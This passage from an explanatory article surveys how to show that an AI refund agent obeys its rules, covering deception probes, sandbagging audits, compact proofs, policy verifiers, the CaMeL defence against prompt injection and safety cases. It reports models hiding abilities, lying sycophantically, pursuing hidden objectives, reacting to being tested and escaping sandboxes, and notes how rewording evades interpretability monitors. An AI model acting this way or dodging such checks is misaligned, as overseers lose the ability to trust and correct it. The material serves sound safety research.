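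*AgentDecept* also probed a different model from the one under study. It replayed a Gemini agent's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations. This method is convenient when a provider keeps its weights secret, but it cannot detect anything in Gemini's computation that left no trace in the transcript.

How well a probe works depends heavily on the examples used to train it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements of five types, such as facts of science and facts within novels. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the type it was trained on, and the probes also worked well on one another's types. The paper then tested them on sycophantic lies, in which the model answered a science question one way when asked on its own, but switched to the user's answer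 when the question came with a note claiming expertise and giving that answer. The probes scored about 0.55 on these lies, little better than guessing. The case of the customer with the telephone story is similar, since a model that gives in goes along with a claim it has reason to doubt.

A probe trained on all the types together, including the sycophantic lies, did well on all of them, so the activations had contained information that the earlier probes missed. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, similarly traced probe failures on Google's Gemma 3 models to narrow training data. Probes trained on more writing styles reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen.

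A probe's success across subjects can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on lies about geography and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. But the lies in all three subjects shared a template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template rather than dishonesty.

Good performance by a probe therefore shows that the activations contain information about the label in texts like those tested. If the probe performs poorly, the information may still be there, because the result covers only one probe trained on one set of examples. The evidence for a probe is itself a set of test results. If a probe catches all of 300 deceptive texts, the rule of three still allows a miss rate of up to 1 per cent on such texts, and sets no limit on the miss rate for other kinds of lies.

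### Activation patching

A probe may find information that the network does not use. Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the directions their probes had found. Pushing along directions specific to one type of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general direction, which had predicted truth across all the types, slightly worsened its performance.

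Activation patching tests more directly which parts of a network affect a decision. For the refund agent, it could work like this:

1. Run the model on a request for 240 dollars in which the approval field says "approved", and save the activations.
2. Run it on the same request with the field changed to "not approved".
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activations of one component with those saved from the first.
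4. Measure how far the probability of a payment moves towards its value in the first run.

Suppose the model pays with probability 0.95 when the field is "approved" and 0.05 when it is "not approved". If patching one component raises the second probability to 0.77, the component accounts for (0.77 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or 80 per cent, of the difference.

This is good evidence that the component helps carry the approval decision in that conversation. An effect of zero is weaker evidence that it plays no part, because a second component may carry a copy of the same information. Patching also creates combinations of activations that may never occur in normal use, so a large effect may not reflect how the network usually works.

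### Feature dictionaries

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, which spreads each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this. Researchers train it to rebuild the activations *h* as a sum

h ≈ f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + … + f(m)d(m)

where each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* is the strength of one feature, *m* is much larger than the number of activations, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. A language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. The result is a kind of dictionary, and an auditor might hope to read off entries such as "missing approval" while the agent works.

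But the auditor sees only the dictionary's approximation of the network, and rewording a request can change it. Ladner and Althoff give an example where the main features of a request concern cultivating a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the main features concern workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would let the request through. They also measured how many of the 20 strongest features survive such changes. In GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym preserved about 11 of the 20 on average across the layers, and having a language model rephrase the sentence preserved about five. Dictionaries for several larger models were more stable but still lost many features. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since substituting a synonym often changes GPT-2's prediction.

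Ladner and Althoff also proved limits on how much the dictionary's reconstruction can differ from GPT-2's activations in a single layer, within a region around a sentence. By training the dictionary with verification in mind, they reduced the proven limit by about 90 per cent at one layer. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to remain. An accurate dictionary can also lack an entry for the concept that matters.

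Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and in one case worse than random baselines. This is not very surprising, because a probe learns from labelled examples of what one wants to detect, while a sparse autoencoder learns only to reconstruct activations. However, a sparse autoencoder may point to a concept nobody thought to label, so it is more useful for suggesting what to test than for showing that something is absent.

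### One behaviour, several explanations

The network from the earlier verification example measured the distance between two inputs. A different network can compute exactly the same function:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = 2 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)

The network on the left has a unit that switches on when x₂ is larger, and the network on the right has no such unit. Both networks give the same output for every input, so behaviour alone does not determine the mechanism.

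A model's weights show what it computes, but not how best to describe the computation. Ladner and Althoff cite findings that dictionaries trained on the same model and data learn different features, and that labels for dictionaries from networks with random weights score about as well as labels for those from trained networks. Kumar compared four accounts of how a model might represent deception: a single direction, a space of several dimensions, a cone of directions, or a by-product of uncertainty in the computation. A probe could work under any of them, but which new lies it would catch depends on which account is right.

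Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a reproducible result can still be explained by the wrong mechanism. They suggest combining a probe with patching and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Agreement among the three methods would be better evidence than any one alone, but they could share a weakness, for example if they all used the same narrow set of conversations.

### Auditing games

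Researchers test whether such tools help in practice by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that in a 2025 game, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored it. Seth and Sankarapu report that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team denied access to the data. With four teams and one planted objective, it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the tools and how much to the data.

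*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by AISI and its partners. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities on certain tests, and added harmless quirks to the honest ones. A second team, the auditors, had to identify the models that were hiding their abilities without accusing the honest ones. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly and accused all three honest ones. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

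The probes correctly flagged one model that hid its abilities, but the harmless quirks also triggered them. Training worked better. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored full performance in every model that had been hiding it, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it was more reliable for removing the fault than for detecting it. These results come from one team of auditors and from models deliberately trained to deceive, and Taylor and colleagues say the results cannot support quantitative guarantees.

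*How to train your model organism* (2026) discusses a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool's output contains useful clues but the AI agent conducting the audit performs no better when given them. In the paper's own experiments, how much a tool revealed about a planted bias depended partly on how the researchers had built the faulty model. An auditor who does well on planted faults may therefore do worse on faults that arise by accident.

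### Compact proofs

None of the evidence so far is a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how an explanation of a network's mechanism can become part of a proof. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

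There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which was 99.92 per cent on average. But each number added to the input multiplies the computation this brute-force proof requires. An explanation of the mechanism can group the inputs so that one calculation covers many of them.

The attention head gives larger numbers more weight and then copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 50, 47, 47, 47, the number 50 receives about 93 per cent of the attention. For 50, 49, 49, 49, it receives only about 53 per cent, so inputs with close numbers are harder. The parts of the network that depend on the order of the numbers have almost no effect.

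The first shortcut follows from the fact that attention produces a weighted average:

1. Take an input such as 12, 30, 50, 20. Its largest number is 50 and its last is 20.
2. Build simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value, such as 12, 12, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20.
3. If the model gets all of these right, a mathematical argument shows that it must also get the original right.
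4. The proof therefore has to check only combinations of three values, and it assumes the least favourable order for each.

A second group of shortcuts uses the explanation more fully and checks only pairs of values. These shortcuts replace the full table of attention scores with a simple pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", which is about 600 times as strong as the next pattern in the table. The proof must use the most harmful possible value for anything the explanation leaves out.

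| Proof | What it checks | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| First shortcut | Combinations of three values | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Pairs | Combinations of two values | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, simplified attention | Combinations of two values | about 4 million | 67.5% |
| Pairs, cruder bounds | Combinations of two values | about 2 million | 34.9% |

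The first shortcut reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. The bound in the last row is weak because it combines the worst values of two quantities as if they were independent, even though both depend on the same number, much as interval bounds allow two ReLUs to be on at once. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was generally tighter for models that fitted the simple pattern more closely. The proved accuracy can therefore be used to measure the quality of an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use because a vague or inaccurate explanation leads to a weak bound, even if it sounds convincing.

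These are guarantees in the strict sense, but they concern average accuracy. The certificate for a model that is wrong on about one input in 1,250 allows for errors on up to one in 21. The shop would need a much stronger guarantee to say that its agent never breaks a rule.

### How unexplained error accumulates

The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices. Simplifying the finished table introduces only a small error. When Gross and colleagues simplified the individual matrices first, each error was also small, but their proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. It therefore allowed for a total error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the accuracy bound useless. The errors do not combine that way, but the researchers had no short argument to show why.

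Depth makes this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a formula for how an error bound grows from one layer to the next:

ε(l) = K × ε(l − 1) + e

Here *K* is the largest factor by which a layer can multiply a difference in its input, and *e* is the new error each layer adds. If *K* is 2 and *e* is 0.01, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and over 10,000 after twenty.

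That paper tries to remove another obstacle, the need to write each compact proof by hand. It derives proofs from a crosscoder, a dictionary that covers many layers at once. In principle, this works for any model that has a crosscoder, but the bounds are uninformative for a complete model with 33 million parameters and informative only for a single part of a layer. Much of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Training the dictionary to let one feature dominate each neuron helped. Keeping only that feature then preserved 63 per cent of what the full dictionary recovered, up from 10 per cent.

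Other work has also made progress only on small or restricted problems. A later study of networks that learned mathematical group operations found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves guarantees about circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour, but in vision models rather than language models.

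### Estimating rare outputs from the inside

If worst-case assumptions give useless bounds, one can instead assume that unexplained errors are unrelated. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that also funded the work on compact proofs, has tried this for estimating how often models produce rare outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) chose tokens that small transformers output on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always miss the chosen token. They obtained the true rates separately from about 4.3 billion runs.

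One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects for oversampling them. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the search as in the original population, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/1,000.

The other approach splits the network's final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated in the sample and treats them as independent. Any first part can then be paired with any second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial cases. If the rare output requires an unusual value of both parts, and each value occurs once in 10,000 runs, the output's estimated probability is one in 100 million, even though nobody has observed it.

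Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because it does not have to find an input that causes the output. For some cryptographic functions, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate how often a random input would. A hidden trigger based on a digital signature is similarly hard to find.

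*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, the search often finds no example and returns an estimate of zero. The second approach relies on independence, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and outliers in the activations distort the result. In practice, these problems mostly make its estimates for rare outputs too high. For a safety claim, an overestimate is better than an underestimate, but neither method gives a reliable upper limit. The experiments by Wu and Hilton also cover only single tokens and inputs whose tokens are chosen independently, whereas the tokens in a customer's message depend on each other.

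### What this could certify for the refund rule

Suppose the provider of the core model agrees to examine it for the shop. The provider could train a probe to distinguish test conversations from real ones, then push the activations in 3,000 test conversations towards the "real" side. If the agent began to make forbidden refunds, this would be good evidence that it reacts to signs of testing, even if nobody knew which sign. If it made no forbidden refunds, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the failure rate under that intervention in similar conversations. The model might still represent testing in a way that the probe missed.

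Patching could similarly show that the approval field, not the customer's story, controls the payment in a sample of conversations. This would support the claim that the model applies the rule, but only for that sample. A strict guarantee for every message would need something like a compact proof. So far, compact proofs have given useful bounds only for small networks trained on mathematical tasks, such as finding the largest of four numbers. Starting such a proof for a large model, which has dozens of layers, would require a more complete explanation of how it applies a sentence in its prompt than anyone has yet.

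An estimate of how often rare failures occur may be easier to get, but it requires an exact description of the inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second language model to generate the inputs. The provider could then estimate how often the agent would make a forbidden refund to the customers this model invents, and the shop would have to judge how closely those customers resemble its own.

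## What can be proved about the code around the model

The shop can prove that its software will not pay a 240-dollar refund without approval, even though nobody can yet prove that the core model will refuse one. The strongest proofs available for AI agents work this way. They assume that the model may propose anything, and they cover only what ordinary code carries out. They don't depend on the model's weights, so they still hold when the provider replaces the model or a fraudster finds a new way to manipulate its output.

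### The refund rule as a state machine

Suppose the shop states its rule as "every payment above 200 dollars is preceded by an approval for the same order". For an order *o*, let pay(o) mean that the software releases a single payment above 200 dollars on that order, and let approve(o) mean that a manager approves a refund on it. In temporal logic, the rule is

for every order o: (¬pay(o)) W approve(o)

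This is the earlier "weak until" formula with an order number added, so approving one customer's refund does not release another's. Dantas and colleagues interpret such formulas over finite sequences of events because an agent's plan ends. A conversation that ends with no large payment and no approval therefore satisfies the rule.

The code can enforce the rule with a small machine that keeps every order in one of two states.

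| State of the order | Event | What the code does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not approved | A manager approves a refund | Records the approval | Approved |
| Not approved | The model proposes 200 dollars or less | Pays | Not approved |
| Not approved | The model proposes more than 200 dollars | Refuses | Not approved |
| Approved | The model proposes any amount | Pays | Approved |
| Either | The model returns anything else | Pays nothing | No change |

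The proof takes four steps:

1. At the start, every order is "Not approved" and the code has paid nothing.
2. Only a manager's approval moves an order to "Approved", so a manager has approved every order in that state.
3. The code releases a payment above 200 dollars only when the order is "Approved".
4. Therefore an approval for the same order came before every such payment, however many events there were.

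The exact claim is that, for every sequence of model outputs and manager decisions, this version of the code releases no single payment above 200 dollars on an order that no manager has yet approved. The proof needs the same assumptions as the earlier one about the code check. It also assumes that the check and the payment tool read each request the same way. If the check read "200" as dollars and the tool read it as pounds, an unapproved payment could pass the check and still exceed 200 dollars.

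The table also shows a gap in the rule. An order stays "Approved" permanently, so after one approval the model could pay out 240 dollars ten times. The formula permits this because the approval came before all ten payments. A shop that wants a separate approval for each large payment must have the code return the order to "Not approved" after each one and change the formula to match.

Blocking can enforce this rule because a breach would happen at a definite moment, and the code can refuse the payment that would cause it. Blocking cannot enforce the rule that every customer who is owed a refund eventually receives one, because a program that refuses every payment would break it. Logicians call the first kind of rule a safety property and the second a liveness property.

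Dantas and colleagues, in their review, consider runtime monitoring, which checks each action as it happens, the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent. Even a perfect monitor could leave some unsafe actions, because it can stop only those its rules describe. The review also found that the monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of steps.

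### Comparing permission policies

A person can check the refund machine by reading the table. An agent that works for hours on a company's software needs a much longer policy listing the files, networks and services it may use, and the agent may ask for more permissions while it works. A person reviewing such a request wants to know whether the new policy allows anything the old one forbade.

Let O(r) mean that the old policy allows a request *r*, and N(r) that the new one does. A program called an SMT solver can search for a request that satisfies

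N(r) and not O(r)

SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". The solver combines a search over true and false values with the rules of arithmetic and other subjects. Suppose the old refund policy allows a payment if the amount *a* is at most 200 dollars or an approval exists, and an AI coding assistant adds an exception for gold-card customers. The search then runs roughly like this:

1. The solver looks for a request that satisfies (a ≤ 200 or approved or gold) and a > 200 and not approved.
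2. The last two conditions rule out "a ≤ 200" and "approved", so the customer must have a gold card.
3. The solver picks an amount above 200 and returns a counterexample, such as 201 dollars for a gold-card customer without approval.

If the assistant had instead lowered the limit to 150 dollars, the solver would search for an amount that is both at most 150 and above 200. No such amount exists, so it would report that the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. This result covers every possible amount, even though the solver doesn't test them one by one. But it only compares the two policies, so if the old policy allowed something it shouldn't have, the new one may allow it too.

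NVIDIA includes a policy prover in OpenShell, its software for running agents in isolated environments. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outbound requests and can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. The supervisor also holds the real passwords and keys, so the agent never has them. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces the use of policy proofs for permission changes in long-running agents and discusses earlier work on access policies at Amazon Web Services.

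NVIDIA also tested OpenShell against agents that tried to gain write access to a protected code repository, in ten 30-minute sessions and two lasting two hours. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that contained write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The setup resembles the refund agent's, in that ordinary code checks the decisions of a fallible reviewer. But the proposal was malformed, so its rejection is weak evidence of how the system would treat a well-formed one.

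Google has released a similar tool for its Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions such as access rules. In one example from Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), a policy allows network traffic on ports 80 and 443 only in production systems. An agent tidies up the expression but leaves out a pair of brackets, so it now reads "production and port 80, or port 443". The verifier reports a violation and gives an example of a request on port 443 outside production, which the old rule would have refused.

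In an example similar to the refund rule, the developer uses the verifier to check that the policy refuses any request that has no approval and does not come from an administrator. The policy's first line admits privileged programs to production without checking either condition, so the verifier returns an unapproved request that the policy allows. Ordinary tests might have missed this if nobody had thought to combine "privileged" with "production".

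The verifier Google describes searches nested data only to a limited depth, which the user can set, and returns "Inconclusive" when a possible problem depends on a function it cannot model. Google's claim that formal verification gives "mathematical certainty across the infinite spectrum of inputs" is therefore too strong for this tool. Google also promises that every violation the tool reports is real. That promise covers false alarms, but soundness requires that the tool never declare a faulty policy proved.

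A proof about a policy also covers only the routes that the policy describes. Suppose a policy allows an agent only to read from a code repository through its web service, but the agent holds a key that permits changes. If the agent can also run Git, which sends data in a different format over the same encrypted connection, it may still be able to write to the repository. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), in 2026 AI agents repeatedly got out of test environments that their developers had assumed were isolated, and reports of this helped prompt NVIDIA to build its platform.

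### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Permissions limit which actions an agent can take, but an attacker may be able to do harm with the permitted ones. For example, an agent permitted to read email and send files could read an email with instructions to send a confidential file to a stranger. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives its user's instructions and the attacker's text as one sequence of tokens.

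CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025 under the title *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, keeps the two apart:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request, and writes a short program that lists the steps to take.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and performs its tool calls.
3. When a step requires understanding an email or a web page, the interpreter passes the text to a separate reading model. This model has no tools, and can only return values such as a name or a date.
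4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may see it, and the labels carry over to anything computed from that value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, and refuses the call or asks the user if they do not comply.

In the shop's case, the trusted request would be the shop's refund procedure and the untrusted text would be the customer's message. The planning model would write a program that takes an order number from the message, looks up the price and the approval in the shop's records, and pays the refund or calls a manager. The planning model would write this program without seeing the message, so the story about the telephone call could not add a step. The story could at most change the order number that the reading model returns. A customer could still give somebody else's order number, so the shop would also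 need a policy that the order must belong to whoever is logged in.

This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on office and banking tasks under such attacks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the protection. Some losses are hard to avoid with this design. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email from their landlord requests, the planning model cannot write the steps in advance, and letting the email supply them would expose the agent to the attacks CaMeL is meant to prevent.

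The guarantee covers only the policies that people write, and it assumes that the interpreter has no faults. The same is true of the other designs, since each moves trust from the model to ordinary code.

### Proofs about ordinary code are getting cheaper

Until recently, few companies could have afforded to verify that code. The seL4 team spent years verifying a kernel of about 10,000 lines. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a software verification company. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and the work took a few weeks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*,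 2026).

The researchers started from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software. Each test targets one entry point of a library and watches for crashes. The researchers turned the expected result into a claim that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the small core of a proof checker called Rocq checked them. The proofs cover 239 entry points and average about 750,000 lines each. That is too much for anyone to read, but nobody has to, because Rocq would reject a proof if Claude had made a mistake in it.

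The proofs also exposed faults that years of testing had missed. One, described in RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, was in an image decoder and took about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory to trigger. A fuzzer is unlikely to build such an input by chance. In another library, a counter that fell below zero could have made the program write outside its allotted memory. Claude repaired faults it found and then wrote proofs for the repaired code.

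The claims about the 123 verified libraries apply only to the chosen entry points and do not rule out other bugs in the same libraries. The researchers modelled each program as running in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a simplified Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers use other processors, for which the compiled code is different. Claude could not prove some programs safe, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for some of these. For now, the results are Anthropic's own account of its own model, and it has invited others to check them.

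There seems to be good evidence that proofs have become much easier to find when an exact specification already exists. The fuzz tests supplied one, "the program does not crash", almost ready-made. The shop has no such specification for its refund rule, and a payment function that never crashes may still pay the wrong customer.

Another experiment at Anthropic measured how much it helps to give a model the rule that code is meant to obey. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four programs containing 21 known logic faults, in which the software breaks a rule it should follow. In one method, the model tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct and looked for the point where the argument failed. It found all 21 faults when the researchers supplied the rule, but only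 eight when it had to work out the rule from the code. When it reviewed the code without attempting a proof, it found 20 with the rule supplied and 11 without. Some newer models could recall most of the older faults without seeing the code, so the totals may be too high, but this probably affects the comparison between having the rule and working it out less. The model's arguments were informal, so no proof checker had verified them.

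In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had a Claude model formalise the company's software for building agents, and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that a checked proof covers only its own formal model and specification, and that these are now the bottleneck. They write for a verification firm, which has an interest in saying that expert help is still necessary. But Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, also notes that someone must write the specifications first, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen when people use a program.

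The proof must also match the code that runs. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. This would help the shop, which cannot otherwise tell whether its provider has replaced the core model since the last round of tests. The designers proved the protocol sound in Lean, a proof assistant, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree. Someone has to compare the Lean statements by hand. The prototype also needs about 72 times as much computing per graphics processor as running the model normally. A valid proof shows which model replied, but not whether the reply followed the refund rule.

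### Harm that satisfies the proof

Suppose the refund machine is correct and nothing bypasses it. A customer returns a coffee machine that cost 300 dollars, and the core model proposes two payments of 150 dollars. The code pays both, as it would have paid the two refunds of 120 dollars, unless the refund machine also keeps the running total from the improved refund rule. With that total, a four-step proof like the one above shows that total payments on an unapproved order never exceed 200 dollars.

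Even then, the two proposals might arrive at the same moment. If the software checks both before it records either payment, both checks use a total of zero, and the customer receives 300 dollars. The proof assumed that events happen one at a time, so the shop must make checking and recording a single step that nothing can interrupt. The library proofs don't cover such problems because they treat every program as single-threaded.

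A less visible fault is letting the model supply the approval. Suppose the developer adds an "approved" field to the tool call, and the core model fills it in. The code still refuses every payment above 200 dollars for which the field is "no". A verifier such as Google's would confirm this, because the developer's assertion covers requests without approval but does not specify who sets the field. The customer who tells the telephone story then only has to persuade the model to write "yes". The theorem would be correct, but the rule would protect the shop no better than a prompt instruction.

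The same problem affects systems in which a model reads a record and a solver draws the conclusion. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to judge what an agent has done. A language model breaks the user's request into narrow questions, ordinary code reads the answers from structured data where it can, and a model answers the rest. A solver then combines the answers. In the paper's example, a user with 800 dollars wants a trip to Paris with a hotel booking that starts on the day of arrival. The agent's plan costs 750 dollars, but the solver rejects it because the hotel booking starts on 15 March and the flight lands on the 16th. Even this example contains a translation error, because its formula only forbids a booking that starts before the flight lands, and would accept one that starts a day late.

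The method was on average 16.6 per cent more accurate than having a language model give a verdict directly. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority vote of three language models. One of these, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the main experiment, so the standard was not independent. They describe the solver's results as mathematical guarantees and the method as immune to persuasion. Both descriptions fit the solver, which never reads the conversation, but if the customer's story misleads the model that answers "Did a manager approve this?", the solver will prove that the payment complies.

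The remedy for the refund agent is to read the approval from the table that only managers can edit, as the original design does. But many rules depend on facts that no table contains, such as whether the coffee machine really arrived broken. For those rules, a proof can show only what follows if the reported fact is true.

Finally, the agent can do harm without calling a tool. It might promise a 240-dollar refund in writing, and the shop might have to honour the promise or lose the customer. It might tell someone that a machine with a damaged cable is safe to use, or persuade a busy manager to approve a dishonest claim. Payment checks prevent none of this. Debenedetti and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that change only the text the user reads. CaMeL can stop a malicious email from making the agent send a file, but the reading model may still summarise that email falsely.

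The shop could also check the agent's messages before sending them. But deciding whether a free-text reply amounts to a promise requires interpreting language, so the check would be another model, and the shop could estimate its error rate but not prove that it catches every promise. If the agent could send only sentences that the shop's lawyers had approved, the shop could prove that no message promises a refund. This would leave little use for a language model, as with the filter that accepted only fifty questions.

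### What blocking costs

A proof that the code blocks forbidden payments does not show that customers get the refunds they are owed. Dantas and colleagues therefore judge enforcement by the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. One of the 38 studies in their systematic review tested agents that carry out transactions through tools. Its checks blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, a loss that Dantas and colleagues call the "verifier tax". Agents that could not take one unsafe action often found another.

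The two figures can both be true because an agent may make many unsafe attempts during one task. If a check has a 94 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, it will stop all of them only 54 per cent of the time when the agent makes ten, and less than 5 per cent of the time when it makes 50. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, so they are too optimistic for an agent that learns from each refusal. A well-built check on refunds should stop every payment that its rule describes, but the agent may still issue store credit or split the payment. It may also give up, which is safe but leaves the task undone.

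The agents might have failed many of the tasks even without the checks, so the figure of 5 per cent alone does not show how many failures the blocking caused. Measuring that requires running the same agents on the same tasks without the checks and comparing how many they complete safely. CaMeL's figures of 77 and 84 per cent are closer to such a comparison and suggest a much smaller loss, though on a different benchmark and with a design that plans its steps beforehand.

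The verifier tax also rests on a single study, and Dantas and colleagues ask for independent replication. They graded their evidence with GRADE, a scale that medical reviewers use to rate how reliable a body of research is. Seven of their nine main claims received the lowest grade, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different numbers. Each of the seven depends on one or two studies in a narrow field. Of the 38 studies, the reviewers judged six to have a low risk of bias, 14 a moderate risk, including the verifier tax study, and 12 a high risk. The other six made no testable claim. None of the approaches they reviewed was at once sound, complete, able to handle large systems, faithful to what people meant, and useful.

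The mechanism is plausible enough that the shop should prepare for it, whatever the exact rate. When the code refuses a payment, it can give the agent a permitted next step, such as automatically sending the case to a manager. The customer would then wait for a decision, and the model might be less likely to try another route. Telling the agent which condition failed may also help. When Zhou and colleagues gave agents feedback from the formal check, accuracy rose from 70.7 to 99.8 per cent over three rounds, while feedback from ordinary language-model judges brought no improvement. But an agent that revises its plan until a check passes may arrive at two payments of 150 dollars, so the shop should correct the rule before relying on this kind of feedback.

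## How the evidence is combined in a safety case

The refund shop has a proof about its payment code, test results for its core model, and several unchecked beliefs. A safety case combines such pieces into one argument. Companies in aviation and nuclear power wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the argument can begin.

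### A safety case for the refund agent

A safety case breaks a top claim into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. It should also list its defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim or its link to the evidence. For example, another route to the payment tool would undermine a claim, and a grader that cannot recognise a promise would undermine the link between a clean test record and what the shop concludes from it.

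Suppose the shop uses the version of its code that keeps a running total for each order. Its top claim could be: "In the coming month, the agent will pay out at most 200 dollars on any order without approval, and it will promise a forbidden refund in writing in fewer than 0.1 per cent of conversations." The last column below gives the shop's estimate of the chance that each step is wrong. The numbers are invented.

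| Step | Status | Main defeater | Chance it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code never lets the total on an order exceed 200 dollars without a recorded approval | Proved | The proof is about last month's code | 0.1% |
| No other route leads to the payment tool | Assumed | Gift-card refunds use a separate service | 5% |
| Only managers can record approvals | Assumed | A fraudster has a manager's password | 2% |
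| The agent made forbidden promises in fewer than 0.1% of conversations like those tested | Statistically supported (3,000 clean tests) | The grader missed some promises | 5% |
| Next month's conversations will resemble the tests | Assumed | A new trick spreads among customers | 10% |

The argument needs all five steps. If *d* is the chance that a step is wrong, then

1 − (sum of all the d's) ≤ P(every step holds) ≤ 1 − (largest d)

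The shop can therefore be between 77.9 and 90 per cent confident that its argument holds. A perfect proof about the code would raise the lower figure only to 78 per cent, whereas halving the doubt about new tricks would raise it to 82.9 per cent. The upper figure will stay at 90 per cent until the shop strengthens the weakest step. If a step failed, the top claim might still be true, but the argument would no longer support it.

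A weak step has this effect only if the argument depends on it. The first half of the top claim does not depend on the core model following its prompt, but the second half depends on how the model behaves. To claim that the agent never makes a forbidden promise, the shop would have to mark the fourth step "assumed".

### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

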